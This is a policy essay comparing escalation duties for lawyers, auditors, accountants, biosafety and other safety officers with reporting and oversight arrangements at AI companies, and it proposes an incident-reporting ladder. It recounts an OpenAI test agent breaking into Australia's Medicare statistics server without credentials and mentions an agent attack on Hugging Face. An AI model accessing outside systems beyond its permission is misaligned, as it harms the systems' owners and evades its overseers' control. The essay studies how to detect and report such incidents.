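A company's lawyer represents the company, not the managers who give her instructions. The American Bar Association's *Rule 1.13* (2023) sets out what she must do when those managers break the law. It is a model rule, so it binds lawyers only in states that have adopted it, and some states change the wording.

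Suppose a lawyer is renewing a chemical factory's permits and learns that its manager has been dumping waste illegally. She has a duty to act only if she knows about the violation, it relates to her work, the law might reasonably hold the company responsible, and substantial injury to the company is likely. She must then do what is reasonably necessary in the company's best interest. That normally means reporting to someone above the manager and, if the matter is serious enough, to the company's highest authority. The D.C. Bar says this is usually the board of directors, though the law sometimes gives the final say to the independent directors. According to the comments on the North Carolina State Bar's *Rule 1.13*, she may need to report above the manager without speaking to him first if the matter is serious or urgent enough.

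If the board won't deal with a clear violation, the company's lawyer may reveal confidential information outside the company. She must reasonably believe the violation is reasonably certain to cause the company substantial injury, and she can reveal only what is needed to prevent that injury. She can't use this permission if the company hired her to investigate the alleged violation or to defend the company over it. The District of Columbia never adopted this permission.

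The rule protects the company, so it covers poisoned drinking water only if the poisoning will harm the company. Another of the Association's rules allows, but doesn't require, a lawyer to break confidence to prevent reasonably certain death or serious injury.

Rule 1.13 also covers a lawyer who believes the company fired her for reporting. She must do what she thinks necessary to make sure the board knows about her dismissal, so a manager can't end the matter by firing her. Under such a rule, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October 2026 would have had a duty to tell its board about their dismissal if they believed they were fired for raising concerns.

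### The SEC's rule for lawyers

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after large accounting frauds at companies such as Enron. The act covers lawyers as well as whistleblowers. Section 307 required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, to write minimum standards for lawyers, and the SEC did so in *Implementation of Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys* (2003). The standards, in Part 205 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), apply to lawyers who practise before the SEC on behalf of an issuer, meaning a company that sells securities to the public.

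A lawyer's duty under Part 205 starts earlier than under Rule 1.13, because she needs only credible evidence of a material violation. The violation can be of securities law, of a fiduciary duty or of a similar law. She then has to climb these steps:

1. She reports the evidence immediately to the company's chief legal officer, or to both that officer and the chief executive.
2. The chief legal officer looks into it and tells her the result. Unless he reasonably believes there is no violation, he must take reasonable steps to get the company to respond appropriately.
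3. If she doesn't get an appropriate response within a reasonable time, she goes to the board's audit committee. If the company has no such committee, she goes to another committee of outside directors or to the full board. She can start here if telling the executives would be futile.
4. If the response is still inadequate, she must explain why to the executives and directors she reported to.
5. She may then tell the SEC, without the company's consent, what it needs to know to prevent or repair substantial financial injury to the company or its investors.

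A company can also set up a legal compliance committee of outside directors in advance. A lawyer who reports to that committee has met her reporting duty, and the committee can notify the SEC if the company ignores its recommendations.

The threshold for "evidence" is notoriously awkward, because it must be unreasonable for a prudent and competent lawyer *not* to conclude that a violation is reasonably likely. This gives a nervous lawyer some room to decide that her evidence falls short. If she is wrong, the SEC can discipline her, but nobody else can sue her under Part 205.

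### Why the SEC dropped noisy withdrawal

The SEC's original proposal, published in November 2002, would have required more of lawyers. An outside lawyer who got no adequate answer from the board would have had to resign if she believed that a continuing violation was likely to cause substantial financial harm. In what is called a noisy withdrawal, she would have had to tell the SEC within one business day that she had resigned for professional reasons, without explaining what they were. She would also have had to disown any document she had helped prepare for the SEC that she now considered misleading. In-house lawyers could have kept their jobs, but they too would have had to disown such documents.

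Many lawyers objected to noisy withdrawal because they thought clients would stop confiding in them. A manager who expects his lawyer to alert a regulator may not ask her whether a plan is legal, so she loses the chance to talk him out of it. Noisy withdrawal could also do a lot of damage if the lawyer was wrong, since investors would assume the worst and the company would have no specific accusation to answer. Congress had given the SEC only 180 days to write its rule. The SEC adopted the rest of the rule and asked for further comments on noisy withdrawal, including on an alternative in which the company would report the lawyer's resignation, but it adopted neither version.

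The objection about confidences is strong for lawyers, because the lawyer-client relationship depends on clients talking freely. It is weaker for safety practitioners, who learn much of what they know from tests and logs. Noisy withdrawal would also have an advantage in AI that it lacks in finance, because a researcher could alert a regulator without revealing technical details that might help criminals. The regulator could then demand those details in private.

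### The auditor's deadline

Auditors have a stricter duty than lawyers because they have to look for violations, not only respond to those they come across. Under section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, titled *Audit requirements* in the U.S. Code, every required audit of an issuer must include procedures for detecting illegal acts that directly and materially affect the financial statements.

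An auditor who finds signs that a company has been paying bribes must work out whether an illegal act is likely to have occurred and how it could affect the accounts. Unless the matter is clearly inconsequential, the auditor must tell management and make sure that the audit committee knows. Many cases can end there, because the company investigates and fixes the problem.

Under the U.S. Code, an auditor must report formally to the full board if it concludes that an illegal act has a material effect on the financial statements, that neither senior management nor the board has taken timely and appropriate action, and that this failure will probably force the auditor to resign or depart from its standard report.

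If the board receives the auditor's report on a Monday, the company must notify the SEC by the end of Tuesday and give the auditor a copy of the notice. If the auditor doesn't receive that copy, it must send its report to the SEC itself by the end of Wednesday, whether or not it resigns, according to the text of the law reproduced by CustomsMobile. Private parties can't sue the auditor over the report's conclusions.

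This arrangement gives the company the first chance to tell the regulator, so an honest board can explain itself before anyone accuses it. But the auditor and the board both know exactly when the auditor should stop waiting.

### The accountants' international standard

Section 10A covers the outside auditors of listed companies. *Responding to Non-compliance with Laws and Regulations*, an ethics standard from the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), has been in force since July 2017 and covers all accountants, including those who work inside businesses, governments, universities and charities. It applies when they learn that a client or employer may have broken the law, including laws on bribery, money laundering, data protection and public health.

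According to IFAC's *Exploring the IESBA Code*, an accountant who suspects a breach of the law inside her company raises it with her supervisor, or with the next level up if the supervisor is involved. She may go straight to an appropriate authority if a breach is imminent and would substantially harm investors, creditors or the public. CPA Australia tells its members that they may set confidentiality aside if reporting is in the public interest.

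The standard for accountants comes closest to what AI safety practitioners would need, because it protects the public from more than financial loss and applies to employees at every level. But it only permits accountants to report outside the organisation and doesn't require them to. They must also follow local law, which may require a report to the authorities or, as IFAC notes, forbid them to tell the organisation about a report.

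### How much lawyers and auditors use these duties

There is little public evidence on whether these reporting duties work. A lawyer's report normally stays inside the company, and she can't discuss it afterwards, so the public doesn't see the cases where reporting succeeds. The SEC seems to have disciplined very few lawyers solely for failing to report up, and few section 10A reports have become public.

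A small number of reports is hard to interpret. Boards may fix problems early because they know what the auditor will have to do next, or auditors, whom the company pays, may avoid reaching the conclusion that would trigger the reporting deadlines. The second possibility is quite worrying, since section 10A leaves it to the auditor to decide whether the illegal act is material and the company's response adequate.

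IESBA is reviewing how its standard works in practice, and firms including RSM have responded to its survey (RSM International's *IESBA Post-Implementation Review (PIR) Survey* (2026)). The review should produce useful examples, but IESBA addressed the survey only to people who have adopted, use or benefit from the standard. The case for copying any of these escalation procedures therefore rests more on their design than on proof that they prevent harm.

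### What the duties depend on

A violation of law triggers all of these duties, so a lawyer reporting bribery can cite the law and doesn't have to persuade the board that bribery is bad. AI safety practitioners are often concerned about acts that are legal, so they have to argue that the acts are dangerous.

Lawyers and auditors can also lose their licences. The threat of discipline makes it risky for them to stay silent, and it lets a frightened employee tell her manager that she has no choice but to report. AI safety practitioners don't need a licence to work, so they can't give this reason.

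These reporting chains lead to directors who don't work for the company. Without such directors, a report may end up with people who were involved in what it describes. In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, a vice-president at Enron, warned its chairman about the company's accounting. Enron asked its regular law firm to look into her concerns, although the firm had worked on some of the deals she questioned. The firm saw no need for a wider investigation, and Enron was bankrupt by December.

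The last step in the reporting process for lawyers and auditors is the SEC, which can investigate and punish the company. A board that ignores an internal report therefore has to consider how the SEC would respond. In most countries, no regulator has comparable powers over the safety of AI companies' models, as became clear in Australia in September 2026.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI ran an internal test in which an AI agent without the usual safeguards of its public models had to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then turned to a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's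 public health insurance.

The agent got the server to carry out its instructions without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, and the Australian government described the privacy consequences as minor.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of test and training runs. The company told Australia on 10 September by emailing an address for public tip-offs at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff there noticed the email the next day. The news reached the prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute nine days after the email arrived.

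Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. OpenAI said it had spent the 29 days between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts". That is a fair reason for some delay, since a false alarm would have wasted the agency's time. But anyone else who found the hole in the server during that time could have used it.

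The existing reporting rules for lawyers and auditors would not clearly have led anyone to tell the Australian government about the intrusion. A lawyer at OpenAI would have needed to know that the company had broken the law, and it is doubtful that it had. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent broke no current law, though the deputy prime minister had earlier thought it might have. Even if the lawyer had been sure of a violation, Rule 1.13 would have let her reveal it only to protect OpenAI. An auditor's duty would have applied only if the intrusion had a material effect on OpenAI's accounts, which a minor intrusion wouldn't have. In October, OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that they could choose whether to notify victims, and said they would welcome a legal duty (The Standard's *Australia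 to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*).

### A ladder for AI companies

A ladder for AI companies should start with events wherever possible, because people can agree that something happened even if they disagree about how dangerous it was. Three triggers would cover most of what safety practitioners find:

- A model gains access, without permission, to a computer system outside the company.
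- The company skips a safety test it has publicly promised, or makes a safety claim that its own staff know is false.
- A practitioner documents what she believes is a serious danger, and whoever is responsible for the model rejects her finding or doesn't answer.

The steps could then borrow from the lawyers and auditors:

1. Whoever finds the problem reports it in writing to the head of safety within a day.
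2. The head of safety replies in writing within five working days.
3. If the practitioner reasonably thinks the reply is inadequate, or gets none, she takes the matter to a board committee of outside directors and to the company's outside evaluator.
4. After an intrusion, a skipped test or a false claim, the company must notify a regulator within 72 hours of the first report, even if it has already fixed the problem. It must also notify any organisation whose systems the model entered, and send copies of the notices to the practitioner and the evaluator.
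5. If the copies don't arrive, the evaluator must tell the regulator within one working day. The practitioner may do so too.
6. A practitioner who resigns or loses her job over the matter must make sure the board committee knows. She may also tell the regulator that she left for professional reasons.

A disputed danger would stop at the board committee unless the practitioner chose to report it to the regulator. This follows the procedural reading of the public-safety duty, under which decision-makers must hear about a serious concern but don't have to agree with it. It would be unreasonable to make a company notify the government every time two researchers interpret a test differently.

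The final duty to report falls on the company and then on the evaluator, as in section 10A. An evaluator with several clients can survive losing one, while an employee may lose her salary, shares and career. She should have to report inside the company, but reporting outside it should be her choice until the law protects her properly.

If this ladder had existed in 2026 and a member of OpenAI's security team had identified the Medicare breach on Wednesday 12 August, she would have told the head of safety by Thursday. OpenAI would have had to notify the Australian government and Services Australia by Sunday 16 August, 25 days before it actually did. The first notice could have been two paragraphs long, with a promise of corrections. If OpenAI had sent nothing, the outside evaluator would have had to report the breach by Monday.

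Services Australia could then have closed the security hole in August. But most of the delay was the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the breach, which only better monitoring could have shortened, not the ladder. The notice would also have needed to reach someone whose job was to read it, so a government that requires such reports should name an officer to receive them at any hour.

### What the White House Accord and SB 315 supply

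On 29 September 2026, less than three weeks after OpenAI's email, President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces its commitments. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and deployment, including to make sure they don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". An internal team will check that the monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess the same controls. An independent committee of the board will receive reports from all of them.

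These promises are valuable because reporting up the ladder requires someone to receive the report, and an independent board committee takes time to create. The Accord even describes something close to the Medicare breach, but nothing in it would have required OpenAI to tell Australia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. It sets no deadlines, and neither the company nor its auditor has to notify a regulator or a victim. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the companies also didn't agree on a common auditor or a single testing method, so each could choose an undemanding auditor or method.

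| | What starts it | Highest level inside | Deadline | Outside recipient | Penalty for silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 1.13 | Known violation likely to injure the company | Usually the board | None fixed | Optional, only to protect the company | State discipline |
| Part 205 | Credible evidence of a material violation | Audit committee or board | "Reasonable time" | SEC, optional | SEC discipline |
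| Section 10A | Material illegal act left uncorrected | Board | One business day per step | SEC, required | Civil penalties |
| Accountants' standard | Known or suspected violation | Board or equivalent | None fixed | An authority, optional unless law requires it | Professional discipline |
| White House Accord | Problems with controls or models | Independent board committee | None | None | None |

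OpenAI could therefore have kept every promise in the Accord without telling Australia about the breach. Its security team would have found the breach, the internal team would have fixed the controls, and the board committee would have received a report. The signatories accepted that it may make sense to turn the steps into law as the technology evolves. The most useful things for such a law to add would be a deadline for reporting and a recipient outside the company.

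Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits of AI developers. A company can't quietly cancel an audit that the state requires, as it could one it had only promised. But section 10A also gives auditors someone to report to when the board does nothing, and a deadline for reporting. SB 315's audits would do the same only if an auditor who found an unresolved danger had to tell the state promptly. An annual report would have been of little use to Services Australia in August.

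### Is a government recipient independent enough?

In the United States, the obvious recipient for reports about AI models is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), an independent division of the Commerce Department. *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by PBS News in November 2026, cites unnamed sources who said a White House office had asked CAISSI's officials to report to it informally. The request may have been innocent, since a president has good reasons to want to hear about dangerous AI. But the White House had just celebrated the AI companies' promises to police themselves, so its officials would have some incentive to play down a report that one of those companies had broken its promise.

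An American agency might also be slow to warn foreigners. It would have had little to gain from telling the Australian government that a leading American company had entered one of its websites.

Foreign governments have their own interests. Australia had failed to detect the breach, and the tabled messages show staffers worrying that OpenAI would announce it before the government was ready. The government later released the recommendations of its review but not the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). It may have had sound security reasons for withholding the findings, or it may have wanted to avoid embarrassment.

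Sending every notice to both the regulator and the organisation whose systems the model entered would solve much of the problem. The organisation wants to fix the vulnerability and has no reason to protect the AI company, and the regulator can investigate. The regulator should have to publish a summary after a fixed period, such as 90 days, with dangerous details removed. Outsiders would then eventually find out if either recipient did nothing with the report.

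Australia may soon test some of this. Its government has accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, including one to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations create no reporting duty yet. Albanese has promised an AI safety regulator with the power to impose significant penalties, as part of legislation planned for 2027. According to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, officials will also consider requiring companies to allow independent assessments of their models and creating an offence for developers who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model from doing harm.

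### Objections to an AI reporting ladder

Critics can fairly object that the field has no agreed trigger for reporting. The ladder above avoids this problem by covering only intrusions, skipped tests and false statements, which leaves out the dangers that worry many practitioners most. A researcher who thinks her company's next model might be impossible to control has no event to report. She can take her concern to the board committee, but the committee can hear her out and go ahead anyway. Lawyers would have the same trouble if their duty covered plans that were legal but reckless. Until the field agrees on some standards for dangerous capabilities, a ladder can do little more than make sure that the board hears her and that there is a record of it.

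Another objection is that people who face punishment for silence will report everything. American banks, which must report suspicious transactions, file millions of reports a year, and investigators can't read most of them closely. AI companies could also file too many reports to read. If a company reviews a billion test runs and the model tries to get round a restriction in one run out of a million, the company will find 1,000 attempts, few of which will matter. This is a strong reason to require urgent notices only when a model enters someone else's system, and to let the company summarise failed attempts every few months. It is also a reason not to punish a practitioner who honestly judged that something was too minor to report.

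The most serious objection is that staff may stop confiding in safety teams. An engineer who casually mentions that his agent did something strange may be giving a safety researcher her first clue. If she has to write it up within a day, he may say nothing next time, or avoid looking at the logs. Lawyers who opposed noisy withdrawal similarly feared that clients would stop confiding in them, and nobody tested whether they were right.

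A reporting duty could make members of a safety team less candid with each other. Leaving colleagues' remarks out of the reports would help, and a company can also promise not to punish people who promptly report their own mistakes, as in aviation. Australia apparently plans to give companies some protection from penalties if they report on time, and the same principle should apply to individual engineers. Even with these measures, a safety team would lose some candour.

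## Biosafety officers and other safety officers inside organisations

A reporting ladder needs somebody inside the organisation to receive the first report. In laboratories that handle dangerous microbes, that person is often the biosafety officer, who also inspects the laboratories and so can find problems that nobody has reported. Like safety staff at an AI company, biosafety officers work for the institution they check. But federal rules support their work, and a university that breaks those rules can lose research money.

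### How a biosafety officer works

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US agency that is the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, publishes Guidelines for research with genetically modified organisms. NIH (2024) requires an institution to appoint a biosafety officer if it does such research at either of the two highest containment levels, works with volumes above 10 litres, or studies gene drives, which are genetic changes that spread through a population faster than ordinary inheritance allows.

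Each of the four containment levels combines laboratory practices, equipment and building features. Microbes also fall into four risk groups, from those that don't make healthy adults ill to those that often kill and usually have no treatment. The risk group is the starting point for choosing a containment level, though a hazardous procedure can require a higher one.

Suppose a virologist wants to insert a gene into the yellow fever virus, which is in risk group 3:

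1. She assesses the risk and proposes a containment level, probably level 3. She sends her Institutional Biosafety Committee a signed description of the DNA, the virus and the precautions.
2. The committee makes its own assessment of the containment, the facilities and the staff's training. She can't start until it approves.
3. The biosafety officer, who sits on the committee, inspects the laboratory periodically. She also gives technical advice, plans for emergencies and investigates accidents.
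4. If a flask breaks and someone may have breathed in the virus, the laboratory must tell the committee, the officer and NIH immediately, according to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*. Other significant accidents and violations must reach NIH within 30 days.

The committee has at least five members. Two must have no other tie to the institution and must represent the surrounding community, as local health officials could. Members may not help approve projects they work on or have a direct financial interest in. If the Guidelines don't explicitly cover an experiment, the committee can't approve it until NIH has set a containment level.

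NIH can punish a violation by suspending or ending its funding for the project and for similar research across the institution. It can also require its prior approval for all such projects. The rules apply even to experiments that a private company pays for, as long as the institution gets NIH money for research of this kind. A dean who overlooks one careless laboratory therefore puts other laboratories' grants at risk, and so has a good reason to listen to the biosafety officer.

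The biosafety officer has limited power. NIH lists inspecting, reporting and advising among her duties, but its rules neither let her shut a laboratory nor protect her from dismissal. Under those rules, if she finds a serious violation in a famous professor's laboratory, she has to persuade other people to act. Institutions can give her more authority. At Virginia Tech, for example, the committee reviews her inspection results regardless of who funds the work.

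### How the job became a profession

In 1955 safety staff from the US Army's biological weapons laboratories held a small conference at Camp Detrick in Maryland. It became an annual event, and universities, hospitals and companies later joined. In 1984 the participants founded the American Biological Safety Association, now called ABSA International.

ABSA offers two main credentials. It grants the title of Registered Biosafety Professional after reviewing a candidate's education and experience, while a Certified Biological Safety Professional must also pass an exam. Both are voluntary, and NIH doesn't require a biosafety officer to hold either.

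Biosafety officers have shared training, meetings and a recognised test of competence, much of which AI safety practitioners lack. They have had less success in gaining authority. In March 2026, ABSA International (2026) was still asking NIH to define the biosafety officer's role clearly and to give biosafety oversight authority and funding comparable to those of the committees that review research on people and animals. An association can improve its members' competence on its own, but it needs a regulator or funder to make employers act on their advice.

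### Where biosafety oversight has failed

Some biosafety committees have barely functioned. In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a group that campaigned against biological weapons and was critical of the committee system, asked several hundred committees for their minutes. Some had none to send, and some had apparently never met.

Institutions have also failed to report accidents. In February 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease, after cleaning a chamber used for experiments with airborne bacteria. Federal law required the university to tell the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which regulates work with the most dangerous pathogens, but the university did so only about a year later, after the Sunshine Project requested its records. The CDC suspended the university's research on those pathogens, and the university paid $1 million.

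Honest disagreement can also delay a report. In December 2019 a trainee's air hose came loose in a University of Wisconsin laboratory that was studying a modified bird flu virus in ferrets. The journalist Alison Young later reported that NIH didn't hear about it for two months. The university had concluded that there was no real risk of exposure. It may have been right, since nobody is known to have fallen ill, but NIH requires immediate reports of *potential* exposures at that containment level. If the institution decides what counts as a potential exposure, it can persuade itself that it has nothing to report.

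None of this shows how many accidents biosafety officers prevent. Known infections of the public from American laboratories are very rare, which is some evidence that the whole system works, but good equipment or careful researchers could be contributing more than the officers. Nobody has compared similar laboratories with and without an officer. The case for copying the role rests on its design, as does the case for copying lawyers' and auditors' duties.

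### NIH's planned reform

NIH has started to rewrite these rules and announced the reform in September 2025 (NIH, 2025). It had already made the committees less secretive. Institutions must now post the minutes of committee meetings held since June 2025, and NIH publishes the members' names (University of Maine, *Biosafety*, 2025).

NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes a replacement that would cover wild microbes that cause human disease as well as modified ones. Institutions would have to give NIH a written assurance that they follow the policy, and couldn't do the research until NIH approved it. They would have to notify NIH of serious incidents within 24 hours, send a full report within 30 days, and post every incident report on a public website. Outsiders can currently get these reports through freedom of information requests (NIH, 2026).

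Under the draft, institutions could also report near misses confidentially to a new national data centre, and NIH would not use the reports to punish anyone unless the incident had caused an infection or released something into the environment. This is sensible, because a university that could lose its grants has a strong motive to keep quiet about a mistake that hurt nobody.

The draft would guarantee the biosafety officer a vote on the committee when NIH requires the institution to appoint her. Institutions without an officer would have to assign her duties to another official. But the draft still doesn't list stopping work among those duties, and it doesn't specify who can dismiss her.

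### What gives a safety officer power

Comparable jobs have features that the biosafety officer's job lacks. The most useful are the authority to stop work, protection from dismissal and from instructions on how to do the job, direct access to top management, and a duty to an outside regulator.

American hospitals that treat patients with radioactive material must appoint a radiation safety officer. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules, the hospital must give the officer enough authority, time and resources to identify problems and to "stop unsafe operations". For example, she can stop a technician from using a leaking source without first getting his department's agreement. She is named on the hospital's licence, so the hospital normally needs the regulator's approval to replace her. Other rules forbid the hospital from punishing staff for raising safety concerns.

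The European Union's data protection officer has almost the opposite strengths. Public bodies and companies that handle a lot of sensitive personal data must appoint one. Under Article 38 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the employer may not instruct her on how to do her job, or dismiss or penalise her for doing it. She reports directly to the highest level of management, and people whose data the company holds can contact her. She must also cooperate with the data protection authority, which can fine the company. But if the board rejects her advice, she can't stop the company from going ahead and risking a fine.

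An employer may give its data protection officer other work only if that work doesn't create a conflict of interest. In 2020 Belgium's data protection authority fined the telecoms company Proximus €50,000 because its data protection officer also ran the department for compliance, risk and audit, and so would have been checking decisions she had helped to make.

An officer who can stop work needs protection more than one who only gives advice, because her decisions cost her employer more. The employer sees the expense of each hour that she halts a laboratory but doesn't see the accident she prevented. Without protection, she may use her authority only when nobody senior will object.

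### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Boeing's case shows how a safety role can fail despite strong formal powers. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every new airliner, but it can't employ enough specialists to check every part, so it has long delegated some of this work to manufacturers' engineers. At Boeing these engineers, called authorized representatives, could approve designs on the FAA's behalf or refuse to. The FAA once appointed such engineers and they reported to it directly, but under a system Boeing joined in 2009, the company chose them and they reported to its managers.

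The 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with new software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Faulty readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

A House of Representatives committee published the findings of its investigation into Boeing in 2020. In 2013, Boeing staff had discussed presenting MCAS as part of an older system, because calling it a new function might mean more certification work and pilot training, and an authorized representative agreed with this approach. In a simulator test, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and he considered the result catastrophic. Some authorized representatives knew about the test, but the committee found no sign that anyone told the FAA. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 percent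 of the authorized representatives who answered had perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

The survey covered Boeing's representatives generally, so it doesn't prove that pressure caused anyone to approve MCAS. Some representatives may have misjudged the danger, and the FAA's own engineers didn't fully understand the software either. Flying also became much safer during the decades when manufacturers' engineers did part of the FAA's work. But a system that relies on engineers to speak up is unreliable if more than a quarter of them are afraid to.

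In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the people whom large manufacturers choose for this role, and made it illegal for their supervisors to interfere with their work. An expert panel reported in 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its programme and made retaliation harder, but could still retaliate through pay and the ranking of staff for layoffs. An AI company could put similar pressure on employees through their unvested shares.

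### Safety roles inside AI companies

Anthropic has had the closest equivalent to a biosafety officer. The 2025 edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, since superseded, committed the company to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer, to whom staff could anonymously report violations. The officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model was safe enough to train further or release, and the officer had to tell the board about serious violations.

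But the policy contained no special protection against dismissal and no duty to notify a regulator. The officer was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer. As a founder, he is harder to intimidate than a junior researcher, and he understands the models. But he also helps decide what to build and owns a large stake in the company, so he would be checking his own work, much as Proximus's officer did.

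Anthropic has since strengthened the checks around the role. Anthropic (2026) describes a revised policy on reporting violations and preventing retaliation, which lets staff ask informally whether something might break the rules. Since April 2026, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors, has had the power to approve the company's choice of external reviewers. These changes make it harder for managers to suppress a report, but Anthropic can still rewrite its own policy.

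Under the framework OpenAI published in April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews evidence about dangerous abilities and safeguards, then makes recommendations that the company's leaders may reject. The board's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release. Sam Altman left the committee in September 2024, and Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, now chairs it. An independent committee that can delay releases is better protected than any employee.

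The power to delay releases doesn't cover the most obvious recent danger. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's and Medicare's systems did so during internal tests, long before anyone would have asked the board to approve a release. Because a board committee meets only occasionally and an agent can do its damage in an afternoon, somebody needs the authority to stop a test while it is running.

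Google DeepMind also relies on committees. Under its 2025 safety framework, plans for dealing with dangerous abilities go to bodies such as its AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council. Senior people sit on these councils, so concerns that get there reach the company's leadership. But the framework doesn't name an individual with the right to halt work, or explain what protects a council member who objects.

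No company's safety officer or council appears to have a personal duty to report to a regulator. California's SB 53 instead requires the developer to report a critical safety incident to the state, normally within 15 days. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, he called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". No court has tested that claim yet. If it is right, an officer with a personal duty to report such incidents might have alerted the state much sooner.

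### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have tried to reduce their control over the people who judge them. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring independent evaluators into the company, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

The difficult question was who would control what the evaluators published. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions. It reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI denied seeking approval over full reports, but said it normally redacted confidential information.

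On 15 October Anthropic announced that six staff from METR had begun working inside the company. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that they have desks, company equipment and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk evaluators. Employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague, but they can't access customer data, privileged conversations with lawyers or the models' architecture. Anthropic can redact passages that fall into narrow categories agreed in advance, but it can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object if it thinks the redactions go too far.

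METR has already shown that it will criticise Anthropic. In a May 2026 review, before this arrangement began, METR (2026) concluded that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. One complaint was that the company had relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk. A biosafety officer who publicly criticised her university's safety case in this way might lose her job.

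Anthropic's other embedded evaluator, Accenture's AI business Faculty, is less independent. Tom's Guide reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that Anthropic will pay for the work and that the two companies, Accenture and Anthropic, already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. METR says in *Featured Research* that it accepts no compensation for its work with the companies, although they give it access and computing credits. Refusing money removes one source of pressure, but METR still can't do this work if a company withdraws access.

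OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms are more restrictive. thezvi describes Apollo's in detail in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask them to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. They can't publish what an employee tells them unless they establish it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, they can report the refusal.

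Assessors also have limited contact with staff. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI approves in advance a list of employees they can speak to. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

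These terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that Altman had promised. The restriction on conversations is probably the worst part, because an assessor needs to meet privately with employees who know something awkward. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI had fired the month before, who wrote that former colleagues were "afraid to speak". Whatever the reason for the firings, a nervous employee is unlikely to ask the company's permission to talk to Apollo.

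Time is another limit. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) says the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose work was often wrong or overconfident. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI, which is a reason to read the magazine's criticisms carefully, but the researchers described these problems themselves. Four months is much better than six days, but still much shorter than the career of a biosafety officer who knows which laboratories neglect safety procedures.

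The table compares these roles on the four features. The entries for companies reflect their published documents, which may leave out internal arrangements.

| Role | Can stop work? | Protected from the employer? | Direct access to the top? | Duty to an outside regulator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosafety officer | Not under NIH's rules | No | Reports to the committee and the institution | Falls on the institution |
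| Radiation safety officer | Yes | Partly | Usually | Falls mainly on the hospital |
| Data protection officer | No | Yes | Yes | Must cooperate with it |
| Boeing's representatives before 2020 | Could withhold approval | Weakly | No | Yes, they acted for the FAA |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (2025 policy) | Yes, with the chief executive | No special protection | Yes | None |
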